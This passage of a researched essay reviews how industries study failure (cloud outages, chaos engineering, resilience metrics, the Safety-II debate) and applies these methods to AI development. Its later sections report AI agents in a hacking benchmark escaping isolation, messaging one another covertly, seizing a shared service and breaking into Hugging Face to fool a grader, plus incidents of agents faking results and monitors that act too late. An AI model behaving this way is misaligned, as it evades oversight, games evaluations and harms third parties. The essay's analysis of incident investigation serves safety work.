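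Outside measurements by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, fit this account. They can confirm that the traffic software was failing, but only Cloudflare could see why its engineers took three hours to find the cause.

### Amazon's website, March 2026

The causes of a more recent series of outages are in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. During the longest, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours.

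The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted this before the meeting. According to CNBC, the senior vice-president in charge also wrote that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems.

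Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", and blamed its systems for letting a user's error have too wide an effect. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, though Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that it tightened its procedures.

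The two accounts are partly compatible. An "AI-assisted change" could be one that a person wrote after asking an AI tool for advice, so Amazon could be right that AI wrote none of the faulty code. But its claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to reconcile with its own description. The AI tool gave bad advice, the wiki was out of date, the engineer acted on the advice, and the systems let the mistake spread. Removing any one of these might have prevented the outage.

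Neither side has shown that AI assistance makes outages more likely. If AI tools helped with 60% of all changes at a company and 60% of the changes that caused outages, AI-assisted changes would be no more likely to cause outages than other changes. A fair comparison would need both percentages for changes of similar difficulty, and the published accounts give neither.

Amazon had a similar argument with the Financial Times over a December 2025 AWS disruption that involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a user for misconfiguring access permissions and said the same could have happened with any tool. Amazon still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution whichever explanation is right.

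### Breaking things on purpose

*Failure injection* means causing faults on purpose, within limits, to see how a system responds. Software engineers also call it *chaos engineering*. A theatre that wants to know whether it can sell tickets when its seat-recommendation server is down might proceed as follows:

1. **Define normal behaviour.** On an ordinary day, 97% of customers who click "buy" get a ticket within five seconds.
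2. **Predict.** Customers should still be able to buy tickets if the recommendations disappear.
3. **Inject the fault for a few people.** The engineers cut off recommendations for 1% of customers and watch another 1%, whose service is normal, for comparison.
4. **Stop on harm.** If purchases in the affected group fall below 95%, software ends the test automatically.
5. **Repair and repeat.** The engineers fix what they find, then run the test again, perhaps with more customers.

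The prediction matters because a wrong one shows that the engineers misunderstood their own system. In this example, they might discover that the payment page waits for a recommendation before it loads.

Netflix made deliberate failure tests famous in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. Netflix's engineers measured normal behaviour by the number of viewers starting a video each second. They later built tests that affected only a small share of viewers and stopped automatically if too few could start a video. They also practised moving all their traffic out of an AWS region.

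Netflix could draw on that practice in September 2015, when DynamoDB failed in Northern Virginia. The company said afterwards that its exercises had spared it any significant trouble, though a headline cited by Gunawi and colleagues lists Netflix among the services the outage hit. Even if Netflix's account is right, we can't tell from one outage how much of its success came from the exercises and how much from spare capacity in other regions.

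A small test can miss failures that appear only at full scale. If AWS had let 1% of its leases expire, the management program would probably have renewed them without difficulty, but it collapsed because so many expired together. After the outage, AWS decided to add tests of this recovery process to its existing large-scale tests. A trial on a few machines would have caught Cloudflare's fault, though, because the oversized file would have crashed even a single server. But testing this way would have slowed protection against new bots.

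Rare failures are also easy to miss. If 1,000 customers in the affected group all buy their tickets successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among a million customers, that would mean about 3,000 failed purchases.

Many failures also depend on an unusual series of events. Over a third of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. HDFS's developers already had a tool for injecting errors, so it had probably missed the bugs that Yuan and colleagues found there. They suggest working backwards from a piece of error-handling code to construct a test that forces the program to run it.

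Tests also can't cover faults nobody thinks to inject. Stopping a test when it causes harm works only if stopping limits the harm, which is true when the test takes down a server that engineers can restore within seconds, but not when it deletes the only copy of customers' data.

### How much failure to allow

A company that wanted no outages would have to stop changing its software. Google popularised a compromise called an *error budget*. A company chooses a target, such as 99.9% availability, which allows the service to be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes every 30 days.

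While some of the budget remains, the team can release new features and run failure tests. If an outage uses it up, the team stops most releases and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. The budget gives developers who want to release quickly and operators who want stability a number they have both accepted. It also lets people see one of Jens Rasmussen's boundaries before they drift across it. If upgrades really are a leading cause of outages, pausing them is a reasonable response.

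The budget works less well for large or permanent losses. DynamoDB's outage alone lasted 172 minutes, as much as a 99.9% target allows in four months, and pausing releases could not undo that downtime. Minutes of downtime also don't measure some kinds of harm, such as lost data. A service that permanently lost its customers' photographs in a five-minute outage would still be well within its budget. Of the 48 catastrophic failures in the study by Yuan and colleagues, 19 involved actual or potential loss of data.

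### Reviews without blame

After an outage, many software companies hold a *blameless review*. The reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew. They ask why an action that contributed to the outage seemed right at the time, and why the system let it do so much damage. They don't punish honest mistakes, because engineers who expect punishment will leave out details the company needs to fix the problem. The web engineer John Allspaw argued for such reviews while he was at the online marketplace Etsy.

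Cloudflare's report, for example, names nobody who changed the permissions or wrote the query. Its remedies are changes to the system, such as checking the company's own files as strictly as customers' files and adding ways to switch features off quickly. Amazon says its reviews, called Correction of Error, cover incidents whether or not customers noticed them, which lets a company learn from near misses.

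A blameless review protects the engineer who made the change, but it doesn't require the company to examine its managers' decisions. In the Amazon dispute, one important question is whether managers pushed engineers to adopt AI tools before the safeguards were ready. A review might easily stop at the outdated wiki, which is simpler to fix. Companies also want to protect their reputations, so they can still publish a selective account after an honest internal review.

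### When safeguards cause the outage

Safety measures and automation appear repeatedly in these accounts. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, and its outage required two of them to interfere with each other. Cloudflare's outage began with a security improvement and spread through a system for blocking bots. Both outages fit Charles Perrow's warning that added safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail.

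Safeguards can start outages or make existing problems worse, and these two claims have different amounts of support. In the AWS and Cloudflare cases, protective systems or changes to them helped start the outages. In most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, something else went wrong first, and faulty error handling then turned it into a disaster. Those failures show that defences can fail or make matters worse, but not that they start outages.

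The second pattern also results partly from how engineers build these systems. If a service can survive any single broken part, a broken part can bring it down only when a defence fails too. Investigators would therefore find failed defences in nearly all its large outages even if the defences worked 99.99% of the time. Successful recoveries rarely lead to a report, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study misses errors the software handled correctly.

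Public outage reports also cover a selective set of cases. AWS promises them only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, and operators write the reports themselves. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services have no standard evaluation of reliability, whereas public agencies investigate car crashes and rate car safety.

There is therefore strong evidence that safeguards can start or worsen outages, even at companies with a great deal of money and skill. The evidence on how often this happens is weak, and none of the evidence supports removing safeguards in general. AWS turned its automatic health-check switch back on the same afternoon. It disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide, but only until it had fixed the bug and added protections. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a device that shares traffic among servers, can remove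 when health checks fail.

To judge whether a safeguard is worth having, a company would need to count how often the safeguard acted, prevented an outage and caused one. If an automatic switch prevents 500 short outages a year and causes a long one every five years, the company should probably keep it and limit the damage it can do. Neither AWS's report nor Cloudflare's includes these counts.

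## Can resilience be measured, and does investing in it work?

A company can count how often a safeguard works. Resilience is harder to measure, because much of it is capacity that people haven't yet had to use. To measure it, engineers often wait for a disruption and then add up what the system lost.

### Adding up lost function

In 2003, the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and his colleagues proposed an influential measure of this kind, to assess how well communities cope with earthquakes. They express a system's function at time *t* as a percentage, *Q*(*t*), where 100% is full function. The loss is the area between full function and actual function, from the shock at *t*₀ until recovery at *t*₁:

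loss = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁

A smaller loss means greater resilience. Suppose a storm damages the waterworks in two towns, Hillside and Riverside. Hillside's supply falls to 40% of normal and recovers at a steady rate in 10 days. Riverside's falls to 70% and recovers at a steady rate in 20 days. Each loss is the area of a triangle:

- Hillside: ½ × 60 points × 10 days = 300 percentage-point days
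- Riverside: ½ × 30 points × 20 days = 300 percentage-point days

The scores are equal, but the consequences may be different. A hospital that needs at least 50% of its normal supply would have too little water for 40 hours in Hillside but always enough in Riverside. A laundry that goes bankrupt after 12 days of shortages would survive in Hillside but close in Riverside. The percentages also don't show how the shortage is shared. When Riverside's supply is at 70%, every household might have less water, or three in ten might have none.

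The measure can still guide spending on familiar disruptions. If Hillside expects a storm like this every five years and a spare pump would halve the loss, the pump would save an average of 30 percentage-point days a year. The town can compare that saving with the pump's cost, but nobody can do the same calculation for an event they haven't thought of.

The measure also fails if function never fully returns. If Riverside's supply stayed at 70% permanently, its total loss would reach nearly 11,000 percentage-point days in the first year and keep growing without limit. A town that permanently lost all its water would also have an infinite total, so the measure can't distinguish a permanent inconvenience from the end of the town. An analyst could stop counting after a fixed time, but the result would then depend on the time chosen. Over ten days, a permanent fall to 70% gives a total of 300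 percentage-point days, the same as for each town when its supply fully recovered.

Researchers have proposed many other formulas, and *A review of definitions and measures of system resilience* covers work published between 2000 and April 2015. But any formula that depends on how an actual disruption unfolded can be calculated only after the damage has occurred.

### Watching for slower recovery

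C. S. Holling's ball can be close to the rim of its bowl long before it rolls over. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that many kinds of system, from ecosystems to financial markets and the climate, might give a warning. As a system approaches a tipping point, its bowl often becomes shallower, so the ball still rolls back after a small push, but more slowly.

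Researchers can look for this without pushing the system themselves. In a simple model, random shocks with variance σ² arrive every day, and a fraction *a* of any deviation remains the next day. The system's variance settles at σ²/(1 − *a*²), which is 1.3σ² if half of each deviation remains and 5.3σ² if nine-tenths remains. The slower recovery makes the variance about four times as large, although the shocks are no bigger, and each day's state resembles the previous day's more closely.

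Researchers tested the idea by gradually adding top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. This is good evidence that the signs can appear in nature. However, the food web was already reorganising when they appeared, so a manager who saw them might have been too late to prevent the shift.

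Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, studied abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate. Researchers can use these changes to check whether recovery slowed beforehand. To learn how often this warning sign is false, they also have to examine periods when recovery slowed but no abrupt change followed.

Even a true warning may not show how much time is left. *Just Before Collapse* (Kloor 2009) quotes Scheffer and colleagues, who suggest that researchers may be able to locate the threshold in systems that shift repeatedly, such as lakes. Researchers can't do this for a system that has never shifted before. Some failures also give no such warning. A large enough shock can tip even a highly resilient system into a different state, and Cloudflare's software crashed as soon as a file exceeded its fixed limit.

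### Asking the organisation

The resilience of a hospital or a company is often easier to measure by asking the people who work there. Erik Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid turns the four abilities he describes (to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate) into questions for a particular industry. An auditor at the flooded hospital might ask who can move patients without a signature, and when the staff last practised this.

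In *Resilience Engineering - Theoretical and Practical Reflections on a 20-Year Journey*, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) note that the grid gives a "snapshot". A hospital could score well on Monday and lose half its night staff to a budget cut on Friday. They also report that Hollnagel based the four abilities on pragmatic reasoning rather than empirical data, and that he later saw a need to add others, such as planning and communicating. If the list is incomplete, an organisation could get full marks and still lack an ability it needs.

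To validate a resilience audit, researchers would have to score many organisations, wait for disruptions and see whether those with higher scores lost less. Little published work comes close to this. *What Is Resilience and How Can It Be Nurtured?* covers 34 empirical papers on organisational resilience. Only four, including a study of insurance companies in Jordan, tested whether a resilience score was associated with the attributes supposed to produce resilience. Such an association is weak evidence if the same managers rate both, since an optimistic manager will rate both highly.

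Researchers have developed many resilience scores. *Organizational resilience in healthcare* covers 35 studies of hospitals and other health facilities, 31 of which produced quantitative measurements. Only four of the 35 dealt with everyday strain such as changing demand. David Woods thinks managers remove slack during such strain that they will later need.

### What researchers have measured

Research on resilience engineering has focused more on what resilience is than on whether investing in it works. In *A systematic literature review of resilience engineering*, Righi, Saurin and Wachs (2015) sorted 237 studies from 2006 to 2014 into six areas, including theory, safety tools, accident analysis and training, and found that 52% were about theory. They said the research was mostly descriptive and based on case studies, and called for more evaluation of systems designed to be resilient.

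Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015), in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, examined 61 journal papers and classed 20 as conceptual and 41 as empirical, counting case studies as empirical. They left out books and conference papers, where much of the field publishes. Neither review's categories separate studies that measured a result, such as fewer injuries, from studies that described how people coped.

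A more recent review, *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025), addresses that question more directly. It screened 5,298 records and found 16 tools for learning from good work. Five had no empirical evaluation. Most studies examined whether the tools gave insight into everyday work or improved staff wellbeing, and few examined patient outcomes.

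Several hospitals, for example, let staff report colleagues' excellent work. In one survey, 93% of staff agreed that this could improve morale and 87% that it could improve care. At a French hospital, 88% of respondents agreed that stress in emergencies had decreased, but none of the changes in that study were statistically significant. The evidence from a British children's intensive care unit is better because it includes a measured result. Antibiotic use fell by 6.5% after the unit gave staff positive feedback for good prescribing. However, a fall in one unit could have other causes, and lower antibiotic use doesn't necessarily mean that fewer patients were harmed.

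There is more outcome research on high-reliability organisations. Cantu, Tolk and Fritts (2020), in *Interventions and measurements of highly reliable/resilient organization implementations*, collected over 1,400 items and found 34 studies that introduced high-reliability practices and measured the outcomes. Resilience is only one of the five high-reliability practices, so any improvement can't be attributed to resilience engineering alone.

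The evidence for some of the field's main claims therefore varies a great deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recovery slows before some ecosystems shift | Measured outcome, in an experiment on one lake |
| Praise for good prescribing reduces antibiotic use | Measured outcome, in one hospital unit |
| High-reliability practices improve results | Measured outcomes, in 34 studies of varied programmes |
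| Reporting excellent work improves morale | Staff surveys |
| Units near their limits need help from their neighbours | Case studies, including the Dutch railway |
| Practising failures protects online services | Companies' accounts of their own outages |

The evidence is weakest for investing in a general capacity to handle surprises, which is what most distinguishes resilience engineering from older safety work. Surprises are hard to study because they are rare and all different, but a trial would be possible. Forty hospitals could agree to train staff to take over one another's jobs, with a random half starting a year before the others. At the end of that year, testers would stage a disruption that the staff had never rehearsed and compare how long urgent patients waited between the two groups. This would be much better evidence than another case study of a hospital that coped, although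 it would measure performance in an exercise rather than a real emergency.

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, was more critical of the evidence. He called the main ideas of resilience engineering and its offshoots "untested propositions" and wrote that no peer-reviewed evidence showed whether any of them were valid. That was too sweeping, since the antibiotic study had appeared the year before. But he also wrote that nobody knew whether these ideas reduced injuries, and a fall in antibiotic use doesn't show whether they do. Cooper, who works for the company BSMS, described his article as a position paper meant to start a debate.

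Researchers in the field accept part of the criticism. Herrera and colleagues acknowledge that health care still needs validated frameworks and practical tools. They report that earlier reviews, including *Resilient Health Care* (Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues, 2020), called for studies of interventions and for methods beyond single case studies. They also report that health workers have received the newer tools well, but this doesn't show that the tools protect patients.

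### Leveson against Safety-II

Hollnagel's Safety-II defines safety as a state in which as many things as possible go right. Nancy Leveson thinks this is too vague to be useful. In a more recent paper, she gives the example of a chemical plant, where "going right" might mean meeting the daily production quota and "going wrong" might mean releasing toxic chemicals. Output and toxic releases can both increase, so having more things go right doesn't ensure that fewer go wrong. She would start from the hazard, the toxic release, and design the plant to prevent it.

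She also warns against learning from success, because past success shows only that a procedure was safe under the conditions so far. At Moerdijk, for example, everyone trusted outdated test results.

Leveson's broadest complaint in the 2020 paper is that Safety-II relies almost entirely on human operators. She argues that resilience and flexibility are worthwhile goals, but that engineers have to build them into the whole system. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", especially if it takes money from methods that work better. Bergström and colleagues give her some support, finding that the papers they reviewed usually expected individual workers or managers to do the adapting.

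Resilience engineers reply that no design is complete, so operators must adapt to fill the gaps, as *safe by design* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, explains. Provan and colleagues (2019) argue that organisations should therefore guide how workers adapt, which requires understanding how their systems usually succeed and sometimes fail. Hollnagel wants people to learn from both good and bad outcomes. Leveson finds this frustrating because Hollnagel spends much of a book attacking established methods and then recommends using them anyway.

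The two sides disagree less about practice than their labels suggest. Leveson also wants systems that let people be flexible and handle unexpected events, but she objects when designers rely on that flexibility to control a hazard they could have removed. For known hazards, she is probably right. If nurses sometimes set a drug pump to ten times the correct dose, redesigning the pump to block such doses is better than studying how alert nurses catch the mistake. But a hospital can't redesign equipment in advance for an event nobody foresaw, so it needs nurses who can adapt.

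Neither side has a decisive comparison. Leveson points to the large fall in aviation accidents, but aviation changed in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one method. In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) argues that the literature on all these approaches pays too little attention to risk, and that risk analysis would help people choose an approach for a particular case.

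### Could any result count against it?

Another objection is that resilience can explain any outcome. People can say that a hospital got through a flood because it was resilient, or that it failed because it ran out of resilience, so the concept can't help them predict which will happen.

The loose definitions make this worse. Cooper complains that Hollnagel keeps changing his definition, and Righi and colleagues put refining the field's key concepts on their research agenda. More than a decade later, Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026), in *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, were still reviewing the ways researchers conceive of resilience.

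Herrera and colleagues take a kinder view, that the definitions keep changing because the field is young and researchers are still working out what they are studying. This may be true, but it doesn't make the broad concept testable. Researchers can test narrower claims, though. The claim that hospitals move patients sooner in a power cut if their night managers can transfer them without approval could easily be false, whereas "resilient hospitals cope better" is nearly true by definition. The Dutch railway study, for example, found no support for some of Woods's specific claims.

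### Choosing cases after the result

Many researchers, like the Berkeley group that studied high-reliability organisations, look for the causes of resilience in organisations that coped well. Suppose staff in 25 hospitals depart from the emergency plan during a flood, which saves patients in ten hospitals and makes matters worse in the other 15. A researcher who visits only the hospitals that coped will hear ten stories of improvisation that worked and may recommend more of it.

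Resilience engineers can reply that accident investigators have the opposite bias, because they visit the 15 hospitals where improvisation went badly and recommend stricter rules. Safety-II is partly an attempt to correct this. The criticism of accident investigation is fair, but the remedy for both biases is to choose cases before knowing how they turned out.

*A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process* provides partial evidence that investing in resilience works. The researchers observed how practices varied in an emergency department's everyday work, selected the best ones and introduced changes. Staff adopted the changes readily, and other specialties copied some of them. This is evidence that the method produces changes people will use. To find out whether the changes improve diagnosis, researchers would have to compare how many patients were misdiagnosed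 before and after, preferably alongside a department that made no changes.

Herrera and colleagues, who study resilience, cite the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's warning against assuming that local adaptations promote safety. Dekker noted that in fishing, the case for flexibility depends on accepting danger.

### Does protection invite risk?

People may respond to protection by taking more risks. Suppose a town has 100 houses on a flood plain with a 4% chance of flooding each year, so an average of four houses flood per year. A new wall cuts the chance to 1%. Because the land now seems safe, developers build another 500 houses. Each house is less likely to flood, but the average rises to six flooded houses per year, and when a flood comes, it will hit 600 houses instead of 100.

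Leveson describes a similar effect in organisations. After a long time without an accident, people become overconfident and change their behaviour, which can raise the risk. This is a general observation, and she doesn't measure how large the effect is. Managers' trust in *Challenger*'s backup seal shows that the effect can be serious.

Resilience may be especially prone to this problem, because a manager who believes the staff can cope with anything has less reason to keep them out of trouble. Cooper quotes a description of resilience engineering as working "as close as possible to the boundaries of failure". Bergström and colleagues ask whether the field admires people for thriving despite risk or because of it.

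Defenders can reply that this objection applies to every kind of protection, including the engineered barriers that Leveson favours. They can add that Jens Rasmussen wanted people to see the boundary so they would know when to back away, and that Woods wants units to act before their capacity runs out. Both ideas could discourage recklessness, but only if managers don't treat remaining capacity as permission to take on more work.

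Accepting extra risk isn't always a mistake either, since people need the 500 new houses. The town should weigh that benefit against the total expected damage, which requires tracking both how many houses stand behind the wall and how often the wall fails.

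## Which of these methods can AI developers use?

AI developers could borrow at least four methods from the fields that study failure: hazard analysis, incident investigation, failure injection, and staged release backed by the authority to stop. Each method relies on assumptions about the system, for example that engineers know who controls it or can undo what it does. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and we can check some of these assumptions against the published accounts.

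### Looking for hazards before an accident

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, divides STPA, the hazard analysis built on Leveson's STAMP, into four stages. Suppose an AI developer lets a coding agent change its production software, the programs its customers are using. An analyst would work through the stages like this:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A *loss* is an outcome the company refuses to accept, such as the destruction of customers' data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that a harmful change is running in production.
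2. **Draw the control structure.** An engineer gives the agent tasks and approves its changes. A monitoring program reads the agent's logs, and a safety team can stop the agent. The analyst draws every command and all the feedback each controller gets.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in turn and asks how it could lead to the hazard.
4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain why a controller might act in an unsafe way, or why a correct command might have no effect.

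The third stage uses the same four questions for every command. For the command to stop the agent, the answers might be:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The team lets the agent carry on while it deletes records |
| The command itself causes harm | The team stops the agent halfway through moving records, and some are lost |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team stops the agent after a harmful change has gone live |
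| The command lasts too long or not long enough | The team lets the agent resume before anyone has fixed the fault |

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the command, how the command goes wrong, the context and the hazard. This is more useful than writing "monitoring fails" because it shows an engineer where to look.

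As an example of a late stop, suppose the agent finishes a change at 2:00, an engineer approves it, and it goes live at 2:15. The monitor's report arrives at 2:30. A safety officer reads it at 2:45 and asks a manager for permission to stop the agent, which the manager gives at 3:05. By then the change has been live for 50 minutes, even though the monitor worked and the officer and the manager did their jobs. If the officer could stop the agent without asking, the change would be live for 30 minutes. To prevent it from going live at all, the company would have to hold every change until someone had read the monitor's report, which would also delay harmless changes by half an hour.

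Delays like this are realistic. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct and analyse a typical AI company with an internal coding agent. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has accepted the code.

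### What STPA has found in AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might steal the company's secret code. He started from a safety argument that other researchers had sketched for this case, and found several ways it could fail. Security staff might detect a theft but delay the shutdown because the company was racing a competitor and they lacked the authority to insist. The agent might persuade a human auditor to approve suspicious work. It might also store information in ordinary files, where a memory reset would not erase it.

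Carlucci and colleagues added FRAM, Erik Hollnagel's method for tracing how ordinary variations in work can combine into an accident. In two of their scenarios, no part has to break. One begins when a company installs a more capable model overnight but leaves its monitors calibrated for the old one. In the other, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code, then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

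These findings are plausible, but neither study confirmed them inside a company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably produce different lists, and they used language models to suggest some scenarios. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. He recommends that a company try STPA on one threat and compare the results with those from its existing methods, which would be a much better test.

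The cost is probably not the main obstacle. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and catching these would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good return, though the number of incidents is a judgement made in hindsight.

A more serious problem is that STPA needs a control structure that stays roughly as the analyst drew it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) listed prompts to help analysts apply STPA to AI. They had not yet fully covered systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems with no single controller. They also left open whether the method would work for AI at least as capable as people. As *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named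 after one of Leveson's books, points out, an AI system can act on the people and programs that are supposed to control it, for example by falsifying the logs they rely on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well AI can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

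The trouble started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*:

- **8 May:** During training, an agent got a task that it couldn't complete without internet access. It tried to break out through a shared service that supplied software packages, and failed.
- **12–26 May:** Other agents began leaving notes for one another in the same service, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity.
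- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **4–7 July:** The agents' activity made the shared service crash. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, shut it down and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. Then the tests resumed.
- **8–13 July:** Agents found a new way to exchange messages and a new way out, and broke into Hugging Face.
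- **16–21 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI made contact as a worried customer, discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

Three outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

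Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they assumed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers, and they broke into another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the program. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI had never built such a check.

Some of this partly matches Mylius's warnings a year earlier about agents storing information in files and staff being slow to shut an agent down. But he had imagined one agent leaving notes for itself, and any long list of hazards will include a few that come true. Still, OpenAI could have asked who else could read and write in the shared service, and STPA would have prompted that question.

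### How good were the investigations?

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's own standard for such investigations. Investigators should establish what the AI did and why, whether its training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address the causes. They need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

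OpenAI's report does some of this well. It traces the behaviour back to training in May instead of starting with the break-in, and in it OpenAI admits that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that its alignment work, which tries to give AI the aims its developers intend, had failed as much as its security.

The largest gap in OpenAI's account is the decision of 27 June. An accident investigator would want to know what the on-call staff had seen, whether they knew about the events in May, who could overrule them, and what would have been lost by stopping the run. OpenAI instead says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It does disclose that by early July the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the importance of the agents' messages, even though another team had seen agents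 exchanging them in May. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a warning didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also didn't publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to solve the exercises by any means. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems.

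The outside researchers had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and private reasoning, invited them back twice, and provided more data after they pointed out gaps. The records showed that The Decoder's earlier article was mostly wrong to say that the agents wanted to steal the solutions.

But they were less independent than a public accident investigator. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They relied heavily on what they call "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the records. They admit that wanting companies to invite investigators again influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

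More importantly, OpenAI asked them to investigate the agents and not the company. The events in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. Neither report therefore explains why a company that had noticed its agents reaching the internet without permission let them continue for weeks. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader called for investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested requiring this by law if companies refuse. I think that is right for serious incidents, because a company is badly placed to decide whether its own management should be investigated.

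### What developers have to report

Some reporting is already mandatory. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk. It also gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

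SB 53 is better suited to learning from harm than from near misses. It treats loss of control as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the July attack qualified. The notes that agents left one another in May were the most useful warning OpenAI had, but they almost certainly didn't qualify.

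Voluntary reporting shows that such near misses are not isolated. The Decoder describes a METR report from May 2026 that covers 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or escaping a test environment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information for the report. The count is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it also depends on how many tasks the agents did and how thoroughly people looked for incidents.

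Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies also report regularly on whether their safeguards still work, using figures such as the time between an alert and a person's response. Companies would give the details to an auditor in confidence and publish only a summary, so that attackers couldn't use the details. If OpenAI had been tracking response times, it would have recorded the alert of 27 June as one that led to no intervention.

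### Causing failures among AI agents on purpose

To inject failures into a system of AI agents, testers can shut down a server, but they can also corrupt messages between agents, delay the monitor, or assign an impossible task. The July tests contained two of these faults by accident, since some tasks were impossible and the agents could exchange messages. But nobody had predicted what the agents would do, and nothing stopped the run automatically when they behaved unexpectedly.

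Testing agents in small groups can miss this kind of behaviour. Suppose one agent in 500 would discover a hidden way to send messages. In a test with ten agents, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 2%. With 1,000 agents, the chance is 86%. One discovery may be enough, because that agent can tell the others. In July, over 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message.

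Testers don't have to run 1,000 agents to study what happens next, because they can create the rare event themselves:

1. They predict that no agent will answer a note from a stranger, and that the monitor will raise an alarm within a minute.
2. They leave a note in a shared folder, apparently from another agent, that offers a way to cheat.
3. They count how many of the ten agents ignore it, report it or act on it. Software ends the test if any agent tries to leave the test environment.
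4. They repeat the test with impossible tasks, and then with the monitor switched off.

The impossible tasks matter because they seem to bring out the worst behaviour. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%. An agent that behaves well on solvable tasks may behave differently when it has no honest way to succeed.

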